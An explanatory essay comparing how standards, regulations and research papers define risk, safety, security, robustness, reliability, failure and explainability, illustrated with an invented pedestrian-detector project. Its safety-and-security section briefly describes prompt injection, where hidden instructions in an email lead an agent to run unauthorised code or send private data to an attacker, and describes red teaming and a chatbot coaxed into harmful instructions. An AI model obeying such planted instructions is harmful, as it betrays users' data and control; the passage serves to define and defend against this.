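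Harding and Kirk-Giannini's practical case for the broad view is less convincing. They compare three imagined research communities, one of which chooses its projects purely by how much harm they are expected to prevent. That community prevents the most harm, as expected from how they describe it. A real community would have to estimate how much harm each project would prevent, and it is very hard to compare work on biased hiring software with work on human extinction.

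### Three meanings of "risk"

"Risk" is a harder term for the team than "safe" because three respectable definitions are in use. Safety engineers will recognise the EU AI Act's definition, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 3*, which combines the probability that harm occurs with its severity. This is almost word for word the definition in Guide 51. The similarity makes sense if Smuha, in *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, is right that the Act is essentially product-safety legislation.

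The two definitions of risk match less closely than their wording suggests, because "harm" covers more in the Act than in Guide 51. *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (Golpayegani, Pandit and colleagues, 2026) describes harm under the Act as ranging from health and safety to infringements of fundamental rights. Software that wrongly rejects job applicants from a minority group therefore carries a risk under the Act, but it may carry none under Guide 51 because it injures nobody and damages no property or environment.

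"Combines" is also vague. The usual method is to multiply, which makes risk the expected value of harm. The chapter *Definitions and Terminology* traces this idea to a paper that Abraham de Moivre presented to the Royal Society in 1711. By this method, a hazard that causes 100 minor injuries a year, each scored at 1, carries the same risk as a hazard with a one-in-ten chance each year of a disaster scored at 1,000. A company that wants to give disasters extra weight can combine the same numbers differently and still satisfy the definition.

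The second definition comes from ISO 31073, which covers the management of risks faced by organisations, according to ISO's *Risk management* (2022). The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Risk Management* (2022) reprints the standard unchanged. ISO 31073 defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", where an effect is any deviation from what people expected, good or bad. Objectives may be financial, environmental or related to health and safety. Treating a risk can include taking more of it to pursue an opportunity, which would be unusual in safety engineering.

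A made-up example shows how much these two definitions can differ. A company's automated vehicles drive 20 million kilometres a year. On average, a vehicle fails to detect a pedestrian and seriously injures them once every 10 million kilometres, or twice a year. The safety engineers have set the tolerable rate at one such injury per 100 million kilometres. Under the first definition, the risk is high because the harm is severe and occurs at ten times the tolerable rate.

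Now suppose the company's managers apply ISO 31073 to a single objective, an annual profit of €200 million. Each injury costs €3 million in compensation, but an insurer pays all except €100,000. Two injuries therefore cost the company €200,000, or 0.1% of the target, ignoring higher premiums and lost customers. A supplier also has a one-in-four chance of delivering late, which would cost €20 million. The expected loss is €5 million, 25 times that from the injuries, so the managers rank the late delivery at the top of their list of risks and the injuries to pedestrians near the bottom. An early delivery would also be on the list, because the standard's definition of risk includes positive effects.

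ISO 31073 lists insurance as a way of sharing risk. Insurance protects a company's profits, but it does not change how likely a pedestrian is to be hurt, or how badly.

The rest of the difference comes from the managers' choice of objective. ISO 31073 doesn't require them to choose profit, and parts of it favor a broader choice. It ties objectives to the needs of "all relevant interested parties", who include anyone a decision can affect. If the company adopted the engineers' tolerable rate as an objective, the injuries would become a major risk under this definition too. The glossary should therefore record whose objective is at stake for each use of "risk" in this sense. The standard also allows terms from a specialist discipline to replace its own, so the team can use Guide 51's definition for the detector.

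The same project is likely to use both definitions. Golpayegani and colleagues used ISO 31073 as one source for an ontology that supports compliance with the AI Act. They had to work from candidate standards because the full set meant to fill in the Act's details was late, and they warn that those standards' terms may not match the Act's. In the Act, "high-risk" is a legal category that depends on classification rules and a list of uses, so a team can't determine it by multiplying probability and severity.

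The machine-learning engineers have a third meaning. Varshney (2016), in *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning*, explains that risk in their field is the expected value of a *loss function*, which measures how far a model's prediction is from the right answer. For a model *h*, inputs *X*, correct answers *Y* and loss *L*, the risk is

*R*(*h*) = E[*L*(*h*(*X*), *Y*)].

Nobody knows the true distribution of inputs and answers, so engineers estimate the risk by averaging the loss over a sample. If a missed pedestrian counts as 1 and a detected one as 0, a detector that finds 9,600 of 10,000 labelled pedestrians has an estimated risk of 0.04. A test report could correctly give this as "a risk of 4%", but a safety engineer could read it as a 4% chance of injuring somebody. The estimate also counts all 400 misses equally, whether the person was on the far pavement or directly in front of the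 car.

Varshney thinks this kind of risk is not enough to define safety. The loss measures error rather than the effect on people, and the average can mislead if the model will meet situations that its training data didn't represent. He defines safety as reducing both the risk and the uncertainty of harmful events, where uncertainty means that nobody knows the probabilities. This covers the crouching pedestrian who never appears in the training images. An engineer who calculates risk from probability and severity has no probability to use in that case. Varshney also counts an unwanted outcome as harm only if it is severe enough, so a scratched bumper might be harm under Guide 51 but not under his definition.

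### Hazard, threat, vulnerability and harm

Writers about AI often use "hazard", "risk" and "threat" interchangeably, as Khlaaf complains. The definitions below distinguish these terms. The first three come from Guide 51, "threat" has the security meaning Khlaaf gives it, and "vulnerability" follows ISO 31073.

| Term | Meaning | Example from the detector project |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Injury, or damage to health, property or the environment | A pedestrian's broken leg |
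| Hazard | A potential source of harm | A moving vehicle that may not brake for a person in the dark |
| Hazardous situation | People, property or the environment are exposed to a hazard | Someone crosses the road in front of that vehicle |
| Threat | An event that can compromise a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability | An attacker installs a forged software update |
| Vulnerability | A property that makes something susceptible to such an event | The vehicle accepts updates without checking the signature properly |

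A missed detection doesn't appear in the table because it isn't a hazard in itself. If a parked car fails to detect somebody, nobody gets hurt. A language model's output, however, can itself be a hazard. Khlaaf's example is a model whose text encodes bias that harms some groups more than others. She rates the associated risk separately, as critical in severity and occasional in likelihood.

Guide 51 divides the probability of harm into three parts: how often people are exposed to the hazard, how often a hazardous event occurs, and whether anyone can avoid or limit the harm. Suppose a pedestrian steps out in front of the vehicle on one trip in ten. The vehicle fails to brake in one of every 1,000 such cases, and in three of every ten failures neither the driver nor the pedestrian prevents an injury. The probability of injury per trip is 0.1 × 0.001 × 0.3, or 3 in 100,000. If the company removes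 the driver and the last figure rises to nine in ten, the probability triples to 9 in 100,000. Better detection mainly lowers the second figure, which is one reason a false-negative rate can't be used as a measure of risk.

"Threat" needs a label in the glossary because its meaning is much wider in risk management than in security. In ISO 31073, a threat is any potential source of danger, harm or "other undesirable outcome", and a threat to one party may be an opportunity for another. For example, a cheaper detector is a threat to a rival manufacturer and an opportunity for carmakers, but a security engineer would not include it in a threat model. The definitions of hazard, "potential source of harm" in Guide 51 and "source of potential harm" in ISO 31073, differ only in word order and seem to cover the same cases.

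### Safety and security

Khlaaf describes safety as preventing a system from harming its surroundings, and security as preventing the surroundings, often an attacker, from harming the system. The engineers Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby draw the same distinction for critical systems. Zhao (2026) adopts it in *此安全非彼安全* (the Chinese original of *Not All Anquan Is the Same*) but notes that it isn't a complete definition.

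The direction of harm affects which methods suit a problem. Security engineers model threats to protect a system from outside harm. Khlaaf thinks threat modelling is the wrong tool for finding out what harm an AI model might do, and that a safety assessment can include threats as one type of hazard. She has a similar complaint about "red teaming". In cybersecurity, the term means staging a realistic attack to see whether an organisation can detect it and respond. AI developers use it for probing a language model until it produces something harmful, which Khlaaf would call boundary testing or stress testing.

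The two directions are often connected. In Zhao's example, the safety argument for an automated vehicle includes the claim that the system has a safeguard for every hazardous scenario the engineers have identified. An attacker then gets past the signature check on software updates and changes a threshold in the perception system. This security breach invalidates the safety claim because the vehicle no longer behaves like the one the engineers tested. Safety measures can also create openings for attackers, and Zhao lists remote diagnostic interfaces, emergency maintenance passwords and update channels as examples. The slogan "if it is not secure, it is not safe" fits these cases, but it does not mean that safety and security are the same concept.

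AI agents connect the directions more closely. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) discusses safety and robustness under one heading and privacy and system security under another, but one of its examples, *prompt injection*, belongs under both. In this attack, someone hides instructions in material that an AI system will read, such as an email. A system that can only produce text may give a misleading answer, while an agent with access to tools might run unauthorised code or send private data to the attacker.

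The directional test and ordinary usage can classify deliberate misuse differently. When a criminal gets a chatbot to write fraudulent emails, the chatbot is undamaged and the harm falls on the victims, so the directional test makes this a safety problem. Many people would call it a security problem because the criminal acted on purpose, and intent is the other common test. The team therefore has to choose whether its glossary defines security by direction or by intent. The choice makes little difference for the pedestrian detector, but for a general-purpose model it determines who is responsible for some of the most serious risks.

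The UK government founded the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to evaluate the risks of the most advanced models. On 14 February 2025, it announced that the institute would become the AI Security Institute, with a new team working on criminal misuse (*Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*). Kyle (2025), then the responsible minister, wrote to the chair of a parliamentary committee that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on serious risks "with security implications". His examples were chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. Most of these are outward harms that people cause on purpose, so they belong to security if the terms are separated by intent, but to safety if they are separated by the direction of harm. The government also refers to national security, which adds another sense of the word, the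 protection of the country.

People disagreed about whether anything other than the name had changed. ADS's *UK AI Security Institute established* quotes the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, as saying that its focus "from the start has been on security". But UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* quotes Michael Birtwhistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, who thought the government was turning away from safety and towards national security. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* (2025) pointed to the institute's partnership with a defence laboratory as a sign of growing interest in military uses. The government said the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech", according to GovInsider's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute*.

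It didn't limit the institute's work to attackers, though. A ministerial statement ten days later, reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025), warned that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them, and called the institute critical to dealing with both. The first kind of risk is close to what many AI safety researchers worry about most. The AI Security Institute now describes its mission as giving governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI, without using either "safety" or "security". A mapping of such bodies should compare their lists of topics, because the names alone would suggest a bigger change than these documents show.

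### Splitting the word *anquan*

Zhao opens with the renaming as evidence that English speakers distinguish "safety" from "security". This evidence is weaker than Zhao suggests, because Hogarth thought either name would describe the same work. But the government could at least make the change in English, whereas in Chinese both names would normally contain the same word, *anquan*.

Zhao, of Wuhan University's school of cyber science and engineering, proposes keeping *anquan* for safety and using *anbao* for security. Chinese has established names for information security and cybersecurity but no separate word for the broader concept, which also includes physical security, supply chains and access control, so the new term has to cover all of these. *Anbao* is already used publicly in the sense of protection. For example, the Chinese embassy in Peru uses it in the name of a joint body with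 the Peruvian police that protects people and projects. Zhao rejects *anfang* because it makes people think of burglar alarms and video surveillance, and rejects a word for confidentiality because it covers only one part of security.

Zhao admits that the strongest objection is that nobody can change such an established usage. *Anquan* is in the titles of Chinese laws, standards and university courses. Zhao proposes leaving the official names alone and starting with new papers, textbooks and project documents, which would give the official name first and the proposed term in a note. Zhao also argues that the change becomes more urgent as the ambiguity is built more deeply into forms and databases. This answer is only partly convincing. For years, Chinese engineers would have to work with two conventions, with *anquan* meaning safety in one document and security in the next, and readers who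 don't know which convention an author follows could be worse off than before.

Some readers will also feel that *anbao* doesn't sound like a computing term. Zhao replies that "firewall", "sandbox" and "cloud" didn't either. Another objection is that safety and security are too entangled to separate. Zhao compares them to causes, symptoms and treatments in medicine, which doctors need to distinguish even though they constantly affect one another. People who study how an attack leads to an accident need a word for each.

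Zhao reports no trial showing that engineers make fewer mistakes with the new terms, and accepts that *anbao* will fall out of use if it doesn't make communication easier. A detector team with a Chinese supplier can already adopt Zhao's first writing rule, which is to put the English word in brackets after the Chinese one. Where an existing document has only *anquan*, the team can ask the supplier which concept is meant.

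## Robustness, reliability and failure

The project report also called the pedestrian detector "robust". Most people who use the word mean that something keeps working when conditions get worse. They can still disagree about what has to keep working and how bad the conditions may get, and they can take some time to notice.

*Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) splits the problem into robustness "of what" and "to what". It attributes the number of definitions in circulation partly to copyright, which restricts access to the standards, so researchers who can't read the official definition often rely on another one.

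### Five definitions of "robust"

ISO/IEC/IEEE 24765, the vocabulary of systems and software engineering, defines robustness as the degree to which a system or component functions correctly despite invalid inputs or a stressful environment. An invalid input for the detector could be a black frame from a broken camera, and the correct response might be to report a problem instead of an empty road. The definition can be applied only if somebody has written down what correct functioning is.

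ISO/IEC 22989, the trustworthiness vocabulary, defines robustness as the ability to "maintain its level of performance under any circumstances". No system literally meets this definition. An ordinary camera, for example, does not work in total darkness. A draft standard on testing neural networks (ISO/IEC, 2025) makes the definition usable by requiring testers to describe the system's domain, meaning the inputs it should handle, and to state whether they are testing inside or outside it. For a speech recogniser built for the German of Germany, a bad microphone is a test inside the domain and an Austrian speaker is a test outside it. Testers who compare performance in normal and difficult conditions must also decide in advance how large a drop they will accept.

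Machine-learning researchers often mean *local robustness*, which concerns one input at a time. Wang, Ai and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition*, give the usual definition. A model *F* is locally robust at an image *x*, within a distance ε, if

*F*(*x*′) = *F*(*x*) for every *x*′ such that ‖*x* − *x*′‖ ≤ ε.

The distance between two images is often defined as the largest change to any single pixel. Local robustness at an image *x* then requires the same output for every image that differs from *x* by no more than ε in any pixel. The output doesn't have to be correct, so a useless detector that always reports an empty road is locally robust at every image. ISO/IEC's draft calls unchanged output "stability", which is a better name.

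A useful detector can't be locally robust everywhere. If it reports a pedestrian for some images and not for others, there must be a boundary between the two, and a tiny change to an image next to the boundary will change the output. Wang and colleagues describe how a model can avoid this by declining to answer near the boundary.

Other machine-learning work studies shifts in the data, where the images a model receives in use come from a different distribution than its training images. Fog or a new camera can cause such a shift. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) explain in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* that researchers typically test the model on both ordinary and shifted data and compare the scores. This comparison requires correct labels, unlike tests of local robustness.

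*The Singapore Consensus*, by Song and colleagues, gives the broadest definition: robust systems "continue to behave as intended" in a broad range of circumstances, including unfamiliar inputs and inputs designed to make them fail. Its example of a failure is a chatbot that produces harmful instructions after a user words the request cleverly. It also observes that much research on AI alignment in practice means "ensuring that AI behaves as intended". Robustness in this sense is therefore close to AI alignment that holds under difficult conditions, which is not what an engineer who tests cameras in fog would expect the term to mean.

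| Question | ISO/IEC/IEEE 24765 | ISO/IEC 22989 | Local robustness | Shift in the data | Singapore Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What bears the property? | A system or component | An AI system | A trained model, at one input | A trained model | An AI system |
| Under what conditions? | Invalid inputs or a stressful environment | Any circumstances | Every input within distance ε | Data distributed differently from the training data | A broad range, including unfamiliar and adversarial inputs |
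| What counts as success? | Correct functioning | The same level of performance | The same output | A small drop in performance | Intended behaviour |
| Who judges? | Not stated | Not stated | A program that compares outputs | Whoever labels the test data and sets the acceptable drop | Not stated; the chatbot example refers to the developer's intentions |
| On what evidence? | Not stated | Not stated | A proof covering the whole region; a single counterexample refutes it | Scores on two test sets | Not stated |

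The row on success matters most for the detector team, because a detector that always reports an empty road has steady output and performance but never functions correctly when someone is on the road.

### Attacks, accidents and Article 15

DIN SPEC 92001-2, a German specification from 2020, divides robustness by the source of the disturbance. *Adversarial robustness* concerns attacks, and *corruption robustness* concerns noise, outliers and shifts in the data. According to Wang and colleagues, the specification treats adversarial robustness as security and corruption robustness as safety, so the dispute about where security ends also applies to these terms.

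The abstract in the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* is more specific. It describes the attacks as "mathematically optimized perturbations" and the corruptions as naturally occurring. Deliberately smearing mud on a camera fits neither description, so a team that adopts this wording needs to decide how to classify it. The division between attacks and corruptions also doesn't match the one between in-domain and out-of-domain tests. Fog, for example, is in-domain for a vehicle built to drive in fog but out-of-domain for one built for clear weather. ISO/IEC's draft counts adversarial robustness as in-domain, whereas Wang and colleagues describe adversarial inputs as unlikely under the training distribution or outside it.

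Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" from high-risk systems throughout their life cycle. The Act doesn't define robustness, so Nolte and colleagues infer its meaning from the article's later paragraphs. Paragraph 4 requires systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. Paragraph 5 requires resilience against unauthorised people who exploit vulnerabilities to change how a system behaves. Robustness therefore covers unintended causes, while cybersecurity covers attacks, including most of what machine-learning engineers call "adversarial robustness".

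The Commission's expert group had included resistance to attack under "technical robustness and safety", but the Commission moved it to cybersecurity in its first draft of the AI Act. Nolte and colleagues found that Recital 27 still explains technical robustness partly as resistance to attempts to alter a system's use. The AI Act's use of "cybersecurity" also differs from that of the EU's Cybersecurity Act, whose definition covers accidental threats as well as deliberate ones. The AI Act's wording is stricter about accidents, to which a system must be "as resilient as possible", than about attacks, to which it must only be "resilient". Nolte and colleagues suggest that this is because developers have more control over accidents than over attackers.

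For the detector team, the most useful feature of Article 15 is that its requirements apply to the AI system. Paragraph 4 allows developers to achieve robustness through backup plans and redundant parts, so a weak detector might be acceptable in a well-designed system. Article 15 contains no metrics or thresholds, as Tamponi and colleagues point out, so it is unclear how weak the detector can be.

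Technical standards should supply them, but DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* lists 4 August 2026 as the start of the project on robustness. The EU has postponed the obligations so that standards can be ready, according to the European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026). Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses. Cars have their own approval law, so the team should check whether Article 15 applies to its vehicle directly or only through that law.

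### One detector, several verdicts

Suppose the team tests its detector on three sets of images, with one pedestrian in each image. All the figures are invented. The detector finds the pedestrian in 97% of clean images, in 90% of images taken in fog, and in 62% of the clean images after an attacker has changed each pixel by no more than ε. The vehicle also has a radar and a separate emergency brake, which stop it safely after 999 of every 1,000 misses, whatever the conditions.

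If each image represents one encounter with a pedestrian, the vehicle fails to stop safely in 3 of every 100,000 encounters in clear conditions (3% × 1/1,000), 10 in fog and 38 under attack.

| Definition | Deciding figure | Is it robust? |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC/IEEE 24765 | 90% in fog | Yes for fog, if the requirement allows one miss in ten. The team hasn't tested invalid inputs. |
| ISO/IEC 22989, applied to the detector | A fall from 97% to 62% | No |
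| ISO/IEC 22989, applied to the vehicle | Safe stops fall from 99.997% to 99.962% | Yes, if the team counts safe stops |
| Local robustness | The attack turns at least 35% of the images from hits into misses | No, at those images |
| Shift in the data | A fall of 7 percentage points in fog | Yes if the team accepts a drop of 10 points, no if it accepts 5 |
| Singapore Consensus | 62% under attack | No for the detector; arguably yes for the vehicle |

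The 62% of images that survived the attack aren't necessarily locally robust either, because another change within the same limit might have worked. Only a proof that covers every permitted change would show that they are locally robust.

How robust the vehicle appears depends on whether the team counts safe stops or failures to stop. Under attack, safe stops are almost as common as before, but failures to stop become almost 13 times as common. Similarly, the detector's 7-point drop in fog sounds much worse when described as a rise in misses from 3% to 10%. Nolte and colleagues warn that a model can look more robust under one accuracy metric than under another, and they point to research on "fairness hacking", where developers choose the metric that makes a model look fair.

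Someone merging the two glossaries could easily treat their entries for "robustness" as the same concept. The machine-learning half of the team could then describe a vehicle as "not robust" in a test report while the safety half described it as "robust" in a review, and both would be right by their own definitions.

### A weak model or a missing requirement

*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* extends to learned models the way aviation engineers already treat fragile software. It attributes a model's failures on unusual inputs to an inadequate definition of the operating conditions and of how often each kind of input occurs. Abnormal and extreme inputs should be part of that definition from the start. On roughly this view, a detector may fail in fog because the team did not specify that it must work in fog, rather than because it lacks robustness.

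The paper then proposes dividing a model's expected error into two parts:

*R*(*f*) = *R*ʳ(*f*) + *R*ᵍ(*f*).

Here *R*ʳ is the share that comes from a lack of robustness, and *R*ᵍ is the rest, which comes from ordinary failures to generalise to new data. If every wrong answer counts as 1 and every right answer as 0, *R*(*f*) is the probability that the model is wrong. The paper leaves the exact expression for *R*ʳ to future work, but suggests using the relative frequency of abnormal inputs that lead to failures.

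Suppose 5% of the vehicle's encounters with pedestrians happen in fog and the rest in clear conditions. Then *R*ʳ is 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005 and *R*ᵍ is 0.95 × 0.03 = 0.0285, so the detector misses 3.35% of pedestrians overall. If the team had left fog out of the operating conditions, the calculation would have given 3% and omitted the 10% miss rate in fog.

*Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety* (Mohseni, Yu and colleagues, 2021) divides error differently, into generalisation error, distributional error and adversarial error. It defines distributional error as the increase in error when the data shift. For the same detector, the distributional error in fog is 7 percentage points, however rare fog is, whereas *R*ʳ is half a percentage point and would shrink if the vehicle moved to a city with less fog. A researcher comparing models will probably prefer distributional error, because it describes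 the model, but an engineer estimating how often the vehicle will miss somebody needs *R*ʳ.

A practical advantage of the proposal is that somebody has to list fog, glare and broken cameras before training begins. But the team could describe fog perfectly, train on thousands of foggy images and still end up with a detector that misses people in fog. Mohseni and colleagues also consider it generally infeasible to formally specify a learned model, because the model learns its task from examples.

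Attacks fit the proposal worst. If an attacker tampers with one image in 10,000 and the detector misses the pedestrian in 38% of those, the attacks add 0.0038 percentage points to the overall error, which is negligible next to 3.35%. But attackers choose when to attack and could make all of those changes at the same crossing. An average over expected inputs is a poor measure of performance on inputs chosen to cause a miss. This is why the definition of local robustness covers every input within the limit, however rare. A fuller description of weather and roads wouldn't have helped either, because the altered image may look identical to an ordinary one.

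### Robust, reliable and safe

ISO/IEC/IEEE 24765 defines reliability as the ability to perform required functions under stated conditions for a stated period. A detector that finds 80% of pedestrians in clear weather and 79% in fog loses only one percentage point, so by the usual measure it is more robust to fog than the team's detector. But it performs worse than the team's detector in both conditions, and it isn't reliable if it is required to find 95% of pedestrians.

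Moving from single images to reliable operation takes some care. The worked example in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* is an aircraft system that warns pilots who are taxiing towards a no-entry sign. It examines 12 images and confirms the sign if the network finds it in at least six. The system may fail to confirm a sign in no more than 2 of every 10,000 taxi operations. If the network misses the sign in 10% of images, and the misses are independent, the probability of seven or more misses is

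Σ C(12, *i*) × 0.1ⁱ × 0.9¹²⁻ⁱ, summed from *i* = 7 to 12,

or about 0.5 in 10,000, which is well within the limit.

Successive images of one sign look much alike, though, so the misses aren't independent. In the extreme case, where the network either finds the sign in all 12 images or misses it in all 12, the probability of failure is one in ten, about 2,000 times higher than if the misses were independent. The paper acknowledges this, assumes independence only to set requirements, and says engineers must verify the system on realistic sequences. The same caution applies to the detector team's 10% miss rate in fog.

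A deeper disagreement is whether such probabilities make sense for software. Hardware wears out at random, so engineers can measure how often a part fails. Khlaaf argues that software failures are systematic, meaning that they come from the design and recur until somebody changes it, and that measuring them as if they were random is infeasible and hides the design problem. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* agrees that a trained network that has stopped learning gives the same wrong answer to the same image every time. It bases its probability on how often different images arrive. That seems a fair answer while the mix of images stays the same, but it doesn't explain why the network misses people, which is what Khlaaf wants engineers to find out.

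Even a detector that is both robust and reliable can be part of an unsafe vehicle. It may find every pedestrian on time but pass the result to brakes that respond too late, even though every component test looks excellent. Mohseni and colleagues therefore apply the term "safety" to whole systems and "dependability" to units such as a model. Conversely, the invented vehicle's detector fails badly under attack, yet the vehicle could still be free from intolerable risk if the backup works as well as assumed and attacks are rare.

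Wang and colleagues found that two standards disagree on how robustness and reliability relate. ISO/IEC 25059, on the quality of AI systems, treats robustness as part of reliability, while ISO/IEC 22989 treats reliability as part of robustness. If an ontology recorded both statements as subclass relations, a reasoner would infer that robustness and reliability are the same concept.

### Fault, error and failure

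Engineers who investigate why a car didn't brake have three words for what went wrong, and two respectable sources put them in different orders.

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avizienis, Laprie, Randell and Landwehr, 2004) is the standard reference in research on dependable computers. It defines dependability as the ability to deliver a service that people can justifiably trust, and lists reliability and safety among its attributes. Mohseni and colleagues instead assign safety and dependability to different levels. In the 2004 taxonomy, a *fault* causes an *error*, which is a wrong state inside the system. A *failure* happens when the wrong state reaches the outside and the system no longer delivers correct service. Robustness is dependability despite faults from outside the system.

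Khlaaf follows ISO/IEC/IEEE 24765, where an error can be a human action that produces an incorrect result. A fault is the manifestation of that error in the software, and a failure is the system's inability to do what it should.

| Event | 2004 taxonomy | ISO/IEC/IEEE 24765, as Khlaaf gives it |
|---|---|---|
| An engineer leaves night-time images out of the training set | A mistake that introduces a fault | Error |
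| The trained network can't recognise people in the dark | Fault | Fault |
| In the moving car, the network's output is "no pedestrian" | Error | Error, but only in a second sense of the word |
| The car doesn't brake | Failure | Failure |

The two vocabularies thus put "fault" and "error" in opposite causal order. Khlaaf's definition of "error" also includes a wrong system state, so even someone who uses only her list can use the word for either the start or the end of the sequence. An investigator who reads "we have corrected the error" in an incident report can't tell whether the engineers added the missing images or only restarted the car.

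Machine-learning engineers use "error" in yet another sense. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) lists three kinds of error in a learned model, each a distance between two functions. One is the distance between the ideal function and the closest one that the chosen type of model can represent. This error can exist without anyone making a mistake. Delseny and colleagues, who include engineers from Airbus, Renault and the French railways, use "fault" in much the same way as the 2004 taxonomy. They say they sometimes use "fault" and "error" interchangeably, and they add footnotes where "error" has its machine-learning meaning. The detector team could instead write "human error", "wrong internal state" and "prediction error", which is easier to do consistently than adding footnotes.

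Both vocabularies place "failure" last, but in the 2004 taxonomy a component's failure is a fault in the system that contains it. A missed pedestrian is a failure of the detector and a fault for the braking system. If the radar detects the pedestrian, the vehicle has not failed. The glossary entry for "failure" therefore has to name the component or system that failed.

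## Explainability, interpretability and transparency

If a test vehicle fails to brake for a pedestrian, everyone involved will want an explanation, but they won't all want the same one.

An AI safety researcher will probably want to look inside the network to find out what it has learned, including things its outputs haven't revealed yet. The field usually calls this work "interpretability". In the detector, the researcher might find a group of units that respond to road markings instead of people.

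A certifier wants evidence about the design. Delseny and colleagues point out that data, rather than written instructions, determine what a learned component does. A certifier can trace a requirement for ordinary software to the lines of code that implement it, but a trained network has no such lines. They list explainability among seven main challenges in certifying machine learning. They describe linear models as easy to interpret but poor at complex problems, and neural networks as effective on high-dimensional data such as images. The detector team therefore can't solve the problem just by choosing a simpler model.

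The driver supervising the vehicle needs a much shorter explanation. At 50 kilometres per hour, a car travels about 42 metres in the three seconds the driver might need to understand a picture on a screen.

The injured pedestrian may have little interest in how the network works. ICO's *Explaining decisions made with AI* (2023), guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, covers several types of explanation. One gives the reasons for a decision, and another says who is responsible and whom to ask for a review. ICO wants organisations to prioritise explanations according to the setting, the use and the effect on the individual.

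### Definitions of explainability and interpretability

ITI (2022), a trade association for technology companies, takes its definition of explainability from the ISO/IEC 22989 vocabulary, *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022). Under this definition, a system is explainable if it can express the "important factors influencing the AI system results" in terms people can follow. ITI adds that an explanation should answer the question "why" without arguing that the decision was the best one.

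The same subcommittee has since published a different definition. ISO/IEC's *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability of machine learning (ML) models* (2025), also known as TS 6254, defines explainability as a property that "enables a given human audience to comprehend the reasons for the system's behaviour". Under the 2022 wording, a detector that prints its important factors in plain English is explainable regardless of who reads them. The 2025 wording requires someone to name the audience, so the same printout could make the detector explainable to its developers but not to the driver. A note to the 2025 definition also covers systems that produce no explanations but that people can interpret for themselves.

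Both definitions are current. ISO published the first edition of TS 6254 in September 2025 as a technical specification, which is less settled than a full International Standard. ISO/IEC 22989 is still in its first edition, with a corrected version issued in December 2025. The draft amendment on generative AI by ISO/IEC (2025) does not change the entries for explainability and transparency. Its European version isn't due until March 2027, according to the catalogue entry for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2025). A glossary that cites only "the ISO definition of explainability" therefore leaves unclear which definition it means.

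NIST's 2023 AI Risk Management Framework uses "explainability" for a representation of the mechanisms behind a system's operation, and "interpretability" for the meaning of the system's output in the context of its designed purpose. For the detector, a diagram of how the network combines edges into limbs and limbs into people would contribute to explainability. Interpretability would include knowing that a confidence score of 0.4 makes the car slow down but not stop.

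The framework also links each term to a question. Transparency can answer "what happened", explainability "how" the system made a decision, and interpretability "why". But ITI's definition links "why" to explainability. Matching the ISO and NIST entries by term would pair the two entries for explainability, while matching them by question would pair ISO's explainability with NIST's interpretability. Neither pair is an exact match, because ISO's "important factors" could describe the mechanism or the meaning of the result.

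*Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, from the EU's aviation safety agency (EASA), describes explainability as the capability to give people understandable, reliable and relevant information about how an application produces its results, with suitable detail and timing. It separates *development and post-operations explainability*, for engineers, certifiers and accident investigators, from *operational explainability*, for the people using the system. An investigator can study the recorded data from one missed pedestrian for weeks, while a pilot or driver needs a few relevant facts soon enough to act on them. The distinction transfers easily to the detector project and is probably the most useful one for the team to borrow, because it determines which half of the project has to produce which explanation.

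Machine-learning researchers often use "interpretability" and "explainability" interchangeably. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim, 2017) defines interpretability as the ability to explain or present something in understandable terms to a human, which is close to what ISO calls explainability. Cynthia Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019) distinguishes the terms. For Rudin, an interpretable model is one people can understand directly, and explaining means building a second model to account for one they can't. She argues for using interpretable models when the stakes are high, so replacing her "interpretable" with "explainable" would nearly reverse her advice.

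A March 2025 draft of ISO/IEC TS 6254 uses Rudin's concept under another name. It calls a model *intrinsically interpretable* if its structure or content holds its decision process in an intelligible form, which, according to the draft, millions of parameters usually don't. It also distinguishes two meanings of "black box". A system is a *closed box* if outsiders can obtain only its outputs, and an *opaque box* if it lacks intrinsic interpretability. For example, a neural network is still an opaque box when its owner publishes every parameter, though it is no longer a closed one. A ten-line set of rules behind a web service is a closed box, even if anyone who obtained the rules could follow them.

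None of these definitions states who judges or on what evidence, so the table gives only the first three questions of the comparison form.

| Definition | What bears the property? | Under what conditions? | What counts as success? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic interpretability, draft TS 6254 | A model | Not stated | The model's structure or content holds its decision process in an intelligible form |
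| Interpretability, NIST framework | A system's output | In the context of the system's designed purpose | The output has a clear meaning |
| Explainability, ISO/IEC 22989 | An AI system | Not stated | The system expresses the important factors in a way humans can understand |
| Explainability, TS 6254 | An AI system, in relation to an audience | For a given human audience | The audience can comprehend the reasons for the system's behaviour |
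| Operational explainability, EASA | An AI application, in relation to its user | During use, with suitable detail and timing | The user gets understandable, reliable and relevant information |

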